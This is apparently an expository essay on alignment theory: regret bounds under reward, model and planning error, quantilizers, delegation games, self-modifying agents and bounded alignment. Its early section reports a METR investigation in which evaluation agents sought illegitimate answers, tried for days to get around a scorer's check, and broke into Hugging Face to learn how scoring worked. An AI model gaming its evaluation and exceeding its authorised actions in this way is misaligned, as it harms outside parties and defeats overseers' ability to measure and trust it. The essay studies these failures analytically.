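A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean either that the model always succeeds at half of the tasks or that it succeeds half the time at each. In the first case, a developer could try to identify the tasks the model cannot do and avoid giving it those. In the second, running the model again would often be enough, if someone could recognise a correct result and undo a bad one.

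### Agents that did not know how they were scored

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents from OpenAI's evaluation knew that a program would score them but did not know exactly how. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

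Unintended faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Within hours, some of the agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the answers they needed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and reject any obtained illegitimately. They spent days trying to get around this check. According to METR, OpenAI had not included one, so the answers would have passed. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

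In the off-switch game, uncertainty about the objective gives an agent a reason to defer to people. The recorded reasoning of the agents in this incident shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, so they had at least some idea of what people wanted. But they did not know how to get a passing score, and they could investigate that without deferring to anyone. Uncertainty about a reward therefore encourages deference only if the agent treats the reward as determined by people's wishes.

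The agents' evaluation error also affected how much harm they did. They thought the answers they already had were worthless, but submitting them would have earned full marks. Agents with a more accurate estimate might have cheated immediately and left Hugging Face alone.

It is less clear whether these agents were reward optimizers in Turner's sense. They tried to get passing scores on tasks they believed they could not complete. But they never had the option of completing a task without reward, so they never faced the choice in his definition between the task and the reward. Some agents also risked their own scores to gather information for the others, which a purely selfish reward optimizer would not do.

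This evidence comes from a single incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied only those that took part in the unauthorised communication. The investigators relied on AI systems to read much of the material, though they describe these systems as often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

### A wrong goal or poor planning

After a system fails, developers want to know whether it had the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly. Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that developers cannot tell from behaviour alone. Their paper is about inferring what people want, but the central argument applies to any agent with a fixed policy.

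An agent can be divided into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is the observed policy, any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π explains the behaviour perfectly. Such a planner exists for every reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

Suppose a server agent always deletes the files instead of compressing them or asking. At least four explanations fit:

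| Reward for deleting, compressing and asking | Planner |
|---|---|
| 10, 6, 5 (the visible reward) | picks the best option |
| −20, 6, 5 (the full reward) | picks the worst option |
| 0, 0, 0 | always deletes |
| 1, 0, 0 | picks the best option |

The second explanation looks absurd, but a preference for simpler explanations does not reliably exclude it. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. If an agent that picks the best option by some reward function fits the behaviour, so does an agent that picks the worst option by the negative of that function. The two descriptions are almost equally long, because reversing an explanation takes very little extra code.

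Simplicity can even favour the wrong explanation. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and explanations like the last two in the table contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would also have to describe their biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate or for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue informally for this last step and do not claim to prove it.

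Further observation does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The problem remains even when both server agents are told about the audit, because their different responses reveal their goals only if they use new information sensibly. An agent that wanted only disk space could also switch to compression because of a planning mistake.

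An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, Mindermann and Armstrong's term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonably rational behaviour. A common assumption is that people choose by quantal response, so their mistakes are random. This is enough to infer a reward function, but an observer who relies on it will misinterpret systematic mistakes. For example, someone who always forgets to cancel a subscription would appear to want it. A more flexible method starts from this assumption, then adjusts the planner to fit the mistakes people make. People must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

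Developers of AI systems have evidence besides behaviour, since they know what they rewarded in training and can examine the network itself. If training rewarded free disk space, it is much more plausible that the agent favours free space than that it cares about the company but always picks the worst option. But this inference depends on an assumption about how reward shapes a model's goals, which Turner and his critics disagree about. Interpreting erratic failures as incompetence assumes that an agent with a wrong goal would pursue it consistently.

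## Which alignment conditions weaken gradually as agents get worse?

A guarantee weakens gradually if a slightly worse agent can do only slightly more harm. The 2e + h bound on regret has this property for a single choice, and a version of the bound holds for agents that act indefinitely. A developer may be unable to tell whether an agent failed because it had the wrong goal or because it planned badly, but can still limit the total loss if both kinds of error are small.

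### Errors over many steps

Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. No plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

If the agent's estimate of the reward is within ε of the truth in every situation, its errors over a whole plan add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). Its model of the world may also be wrong. If the model goes wrong with probability at most q at each step, its predictions still hold after t steps with probability at least (1 − q)ᵗ. A wrong prediction can change the reward for a step by at most 1, so the model adds an error of at most

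Σ γᵗ(1 − (1 − q)ᵗ) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

The sum of the two errors is the e in the 2e + h bound. With a planning error of h,

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + [2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − q))] + h.

The three terms are the losses from reward error, model error and planning error. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves this bound with a fourth term for agents that discount the future too heavily. The table gives the loss from each error when γ is 0.99.

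| Error | Most it can cost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reward wrong by 0.01 at every step | 2 |
| Model wrong with probability 0.0001 per step | 2 |
| Model wrong with probability 0.001 per step | 18 |
| Model wrong with probability 0.01 per step | 99.5 |
| Whole plan 0.01 below the best | 0.01 |
| Each new choice up to 0.01 below the best | 1 |

An error of 0.01 in an agent's reward estimates can reduce its total reward by 2. Suppose one course of action earns 1 at every step and another earns 0.98, but the agent estimates both at 0.99. It may choose the worse one and lose 0.02 per step, which adds up to 2.

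As with plans of a fixed length, model errors increase the loss much more than reward errors do. In this example, the model must be about 100 times more accurate than the reward estimate to keep the loss equally small.

Random errors in reward estimates cancel out less than one might expect. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which each estimate is independently too high or too low by ε, and the expected loss is still a quarter of the worst case. The agent chooses whichever option it overrates, so its errors can only lower the reward it gets.

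An agent that uses the wrong discount factor can choose a much worse plan. Suppose the correct factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. Plan A gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards. Plan B gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. The agent prefers plan A, even though with the correct factor plan A is worth 6.8 and plan B is worth 93.2.

### Rewards that are accurate on average

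The bound requires a limit on the reward error in every situation, but developers usually measure a learned reward function's average error on a set of test cases. That average can be tiny even when the agent's regret is large, a problem Lukas Fluri and colleagues have studied.

Suppose one test case in 1,000 shows the server agent deleting irreplaceable records. The learned reward function is correct on every other case but gives this deletion 10 instead of −20. Its average error is only 0.03, but an agent that maximises it deletes the records and has a regret of 26. If deletion were one test case in a million, the average error would fall to 0.00003, but the regret would still be 26.

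The average error gives a useful bound on regret if the test cases cover every option well enough. Suppose the average error is a and every option makes up at least a share d of the cases. The errors for the best option and the chosen one then add up to at most a/d, so an agent that plans perfectly has a regret of at most a/d. In the example this is 0.03/0.001 = 30, slightly above the actual regret of 26. Halving the average error halves the bound if d stays the same.

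Coverage is hard to achieve for long plans. If the test cases come from an agent that chooses randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps, any particular plan appears about once in a million cases. To keep regret below 1, the average error for whole plans would have to be below one in a million.

### Choosing from a trusted distribution

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which limit a harm without having to estimate it. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those careful administrators take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by its own estimates of their value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

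No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the trusted distribution)/q.

Suppose administrators destroy irreplaceable records in one batch out of 30,000, doing 30 units of harm each time. Their expected harm is 0.001 units per batch. An agent that picks from the top 1% of their actions does at most 0.1 units of expected harm per batch, equivalent to destroying records in one batch out of 300. This limit holds even if the agent doesn't know that records matter or its estimates are completely wrong, though bad estimates make it less useful.

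In the earlier example of a million scripts, half compress the files and one deletes them. An agent that maximises the visible reward always picks the script that deletes the files. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running that script, and its average true reward is 5.997.

A quantilizer can also be usable when exponential optimisation is unusable at every level of pressure. When one script in 100 deletes the files, the exponential rule never averages more than about 3.9, which is worse than the 5 from asking the administrator. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of the scripts averages 5.48, because it deletes the files 2% of the time and compresses them otherwise. But picking from the top 1% would be disastrous, because every script in that group deletes the files.

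The trusted distribution must therefore have a low expected cost, including costs that nobody measures, and that cost must still be acceptable when multiplied by 1/q. The distribution must also contain useful actions. If administrators would think of a solution only once in a billion times, an agent that picks from the top 1% of their actions will hardly ever find it.

An action must also do about as much harm when the agent takes it as when a person does. Before deleting a file, an administrator may tell a colleague to save a copy, and an agent that imitates only the deletion will do more damage. Someone who knows how the agent chooses actions could also plant a harmful one that the agent will rank highly.

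The agent needs to reproduce the distribution accurately. Suppose its version differs from the real one by a total probability of δ, and no action costs more than C. The limit rises to

(expected cost of the trusted distribution + δC)/q.

With C = 30 and δ = 0.0001, the limit for the top 1% rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which is still gradual. But if the imitation were wrong in one case out of 100, the limit would allow the maximum cost of 30.

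Repeated choices weaken the bound further. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, and the agent picks each from the top 1%, the pair can become 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. With three such actions, the factor can reach a million. Applying the method once to whole plans limits the factor to 100, but the agent has to sample and rank complete plans.

### Agents acting for several people

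A bound for one agent doesn't ensure good results when agents working for different people affect one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal leaves all decisions to one agent. It splits the principals' loss into one part from misalignment between each agent and its principal and another from how well the agents play.

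For one principal and one agent, the condition that weakens gradually is the 2e + h bound. The agent's payoffs have to be shifted and rescaled first, because multiplying them all by ten would not change its preferences. After rescaling, e is the largest difference between the agent's payoff and the principal's for any outcome, which depends on the agent's goal. The agent's ability determines h, which is how far it falls short of the best payoff it could get by its own measure.

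In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway (A) and a beachfront road (B). The cars' goals differ from their passengers' goals.

| Car 1, car 2 | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it in the only equilibrium. The passengers then get 5 in total, which is 5 less than in the best outcome.

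Applying the bound starts with rescaling the first car's payoffs to run from 2 to 4, like its passenger's, which leaves a largest difference of about 1.33. The second car's payoffs already have the right scale and differ from its passenger's by at most 1. Misalignment therefore contributes at most 2 × (1.33 + 1), or about 4.67.

The contribution from play is how much better the passengers' best outcome would be for the cars, measured in the rescaled payoffs. The first car would lose 0.33 and the second would gain 3, a net gain of 2.67. The bound on the passengers' loss is therefore about 7.33, and their actual loss is 5.

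Each car here chooses perfectly given what the other does, but they fail to cooperate. Taking separate routes would raise their own total from 6 to 8. Sourbut and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's individual capability from the group's ability to cooperate. If the cars cooperate well enough to average a total of 7, the passengers lose between 0.875 and 4.5, depending mostly on which car gives way.

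Better alignment alone would not solve the problem. Even if each car had exactly its passenger's payoffs, the best outcome would be one equilibrium, but there would be another with the first car on the motorway and the second on the beachfront. Neither car could gain by switching alone, and the passengers would still lose 4.

Perfectly aligned agents that cooperate perfectly may still give some principals too much weight. If one agent's payoffs are ten times its principal's and another agent's payoffs equal its principal's, maximising the agents' total payoff gives the first principal ten times as much weight as the second. The result is efficient, meaning no principal can gain without another losing, but it may not maximise the principals' total payoff.

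Small errors can also destroy almost all the benefit of a group's work. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any level of individual error above zero, there is a game whose exact equilibrium gives every player its highest possible payoff, while an approximate equilibrium gives them almost the lowest. They measure an agent's error as a share of what it could gain given the others' choices, so if the others have chosen badly, an agent may get 90% of what is available and end up with almost nothing.

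This can't happen if every approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the distance is at most Δ, the average loss from individual errors is at most 2Δ. So a designer who wants a group's guarantee to weaken gradually has to check the structure of the game as well as the quality of the agents.

Sourbut and colleagues tested their bounds on randomly generated games. The principals' average payoff rose with alignment, individual capability and cooperation. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, where coordinating was easy. The bounds became looser in larger games. Alignment was much easier to estimate from limited observations than capability was, because an observer who never sees the better alternatives can't tell how much the agents missed.

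Estimates of alignment still depend on which outcomes the measure covers. As with average reward error, the measured distance between two sets of preferences can be zero if they differ only on outcomes that the measure does not cover.

### Agents that modify themselves

All these bounds assume the agent stays the same. Tětek and colleagues show that small errors can have much larger effects when an agent can change its own decision rule. An AI system might do this directly by editing its code, or indirectly by influencing its operator or the development of its successor.

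Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that an idealised agent won't modify itself in a way that leads to a worse result if it judges future versions of itself by its current goals and predicts their behaviour correctly. Tětek and colleagues ask what happens when the agent has one of four imperfections: a planning error, an inaccurate reward function, an inaccurate model of the world, or too strong a preference for early rewards.

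Only planning error gets worse over time. Suppose the agent's initial plan, including any changes to itself, is within ε of the best plan. By step t, the expected loss from that point onwards can be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). A loss that begins far in the future counts for very little today, so the agent can accept a change that will eventually ruin its performance and still be within ε of the best plan now.

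With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows as follows.

| Steps since the start | Most the agent can lose from then on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 800 | 31 |
| 917 or more | 100 |

The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the faster the loss can reach its maximum. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the loss can reach it after 66 steps.

An agent with any of the other three imperfections still plans perfectly by its own estimates. It won't adopt a rule that it expects to do worse, so self-modification doesn't raise the limit on its loss, though that limit may already be large, as the 99.5 for model error shows. If the agent also has a planning error, however small, the exponential term returns.

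Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its principal cares that little about later rewards, the total loss as judged today is still at most ε. But designers often use discounting only to make planning easier, and still care about the distant future themselves. To keep the possible loss below 1 after 1,000 steps in the example, they would need a planning error below about 0.00004.

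This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, that its rewards don't penalise self-modification, and that nobody corrects it. Human oversight could interrupt the deterioration, but only if the agent's modifications leave it willing to accept correction.

### Delegating some decisions

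A principal who can't guarantee an agent's behaviour in every situation may still have good reason to use it for particular jobs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares delegating every possible decision with delegating decisions of a certain kind.

Delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a principal can expect to do at least as well by delegating any decision as by making it herself only if the agent shares every preference between actions that she would have if she knew its beliefs and values. If the agent lacks even one of these preferences, there is a decision that she would rather make herself.

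This condition fails suddenly because it allows no loss. An agent whose estimates are all within e of the principal's will violate it as soon as two options are close enough in value, but the principal still loses at most 2e per choice by her own estimates. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that delegation never does harm, but leaves open a guarantee that the harm is small.

Limiting the range of decisions makes disagreement less important. Herrmann and colleagues describe an adviser who gives a 60% chance of rain when it is certain to rain and a 40% chance when it is certain not to. Whatever the price of a bet that pays 1 if it rains, a person who knows nothing about the weather can let this adviser decide whether to buy it. At a price of 0.9, someone who understood the adviser's underconfidence would buy the bet after a 60% forecast, while the adviser would refuse it. But the person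 would have refused it on her own, so she loses nothing by delegating.

In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding, but opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 3 less to him than to her.

| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
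|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob | 1.92 |
| Someone with Bob's information and Alice's values | 2.33 |

Bob's information is worth 0.33 to Alice, but she loses 0.42 because his values differ from hers, so she shouldn't delegate to him. If the value he placed on opening the box differed from hers by less than 1, he would always make the same choice as a perfectly aligned adviser, and delegating would be worthwhile despite the misalignment.

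An agent may also have access to better opportunities, which Herrmann and colleagues call greater reach. In their example, Alice can choose among three boxes with an average payoff of about 0.67, while Bob can also reach two better ones, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating to Bob even if he kept 1 for himself each time. Greater reach can be dangerous, because an agent with access to more of a company's systems can do more damage.

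The rule for comparing agents subtracts the gains from good decisions from the losses from bad ones, and delegates to the agent with the lower score. Missed opportunities count as losses, which can produce strange results when the agents face different problems. Suppose Alice always earns 1. Bob earns 4 half the time and misses an opportunity worth 4 the other half, so he averages 2. Bob's score is 0 and Alice's is −1, so the rule rejects Bob even though he earns twice as much on average. Comparing average payoffs would avoid this.

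Either way, the guarantee concerns the average loss over the problems the principal expects. If an agent makes the wrong choice slightly more often, that average rises only slightly. But a rare disaster may barely affect it, and the principal may misjudge how common such disasters are. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from experience which decisions to delegate, but warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

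### Approximate agreements and acceptable behaviour

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that AI systems should follow agreements that people with different values would endorse under the right conditions. Reaching such agreements takes a lot of time and effort even for advanced AI, and may take too long when many people have a stake in the decision. The paper therefore proposes that systems approximate these agreements with a set of simpler methods that are less accurate but take less effort.

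On the server, a full agreement might require the administrator, the auditor and everyone with files there to discuss each batch. A quicker substitute would be a rule that the agent must ask people before destroying anything they might need. The agent could use the rule for ordinary files and consult people about unusual ones.

This approach would weaken gradually if each simple method were close to the full agreement by the agreement's own standards. If the estimated value of each option were off by at most e, the loss would be at most 2e, plus the loss from the effort itself. It is hard to find that limit without first working out the agreement. An agent also has to recognise when a rule no longer fits the situation, and it may be most confident in a familiar rule just when it should spend more time.

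*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a weaker condition. It defines an agent as boundedly aligned if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" for almost everyone it affects. The idea is analogous to bounded rationality, the theory that people look for good enough decisions because they can't find the best ones.

Minai argues that perfect alignment is impossible for a generally intelligent agent, because abilities that would make it useful, such as autonomy and creativity, would also enable it to deceive and harm people. He thinks people should expect no more of such agents than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. To achieve even this, he recommends building agents that people can understand, giving them traits that make them easier to align, and teaching them ethics throughout training instead of at the end.

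His definition describes a goal without giving a numerical bound. Like the 50% time horizon, it doesn't distinguish harmless failures from disasters. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, the other 100 could cause minor annoyances or fatal accidents.

The comparison with people is also limited, because a person who behaves badly once in 10,000 decisions usually affects a few others, while copies of one AI system may make the same mistake everywhere at once. The definition also requires acceptable behaviour only towards almost everyone, so an agent could satisfy it while repeatedly harming the same small group. A designer could turn bounded alignment into a gradual guarantee by also limiting the harm from each decision and the number of decisions that can fail together.

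### How each guarantee weakens

The table compares these conditions with the bounds from the Oversight Game, competition between AI designers and prover-estimator debate.

| Condition | What the agent must compute | How the guarantee weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors in every situation | rewards, predictions and a nearly best plan | in proportion to reward and planning errors, and much faster with model error |
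| Small average reward error | a plan that is best by the learned reward | in proportion to the error divided by the share of test cases showing the rarest option |
| Quantilizer | a ranking of actions and samples from a trusted distribution | in proportion to the trusted distribution's cost and to 1/q |
| Delegation game | a good response to the other agents | misalignment and poor play add separate losses, but small errors can ruin some games |
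| Self-modifying agent | a nearly best plan that includes changes to itself | in proportion to planning error, but exponentially over time |
| Delegation case by case | good enough choices on the expected problems | the average loss rises with the frequency and cost of wrong choices |
| Resource-rational contractualism | a cheap approximation to an agreement | depends on the error of each approximation |
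| Bounded alignment | acceptable actions in almost every case | unacceptable actions become more common, with no limit on their harm |
| Oversight Game | whether acting without asking raises its own payoff | in proportion to the difference between its reward and the human's |
| Competition between designers, exact version | for each designer, a nearly best rule for its model | by at most the gain a designer could still make by switching |
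| Prover-estimator debate | answers to sub-claims and probabilities that the prover can't exploit | in proportion to training error, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the argument's depth |
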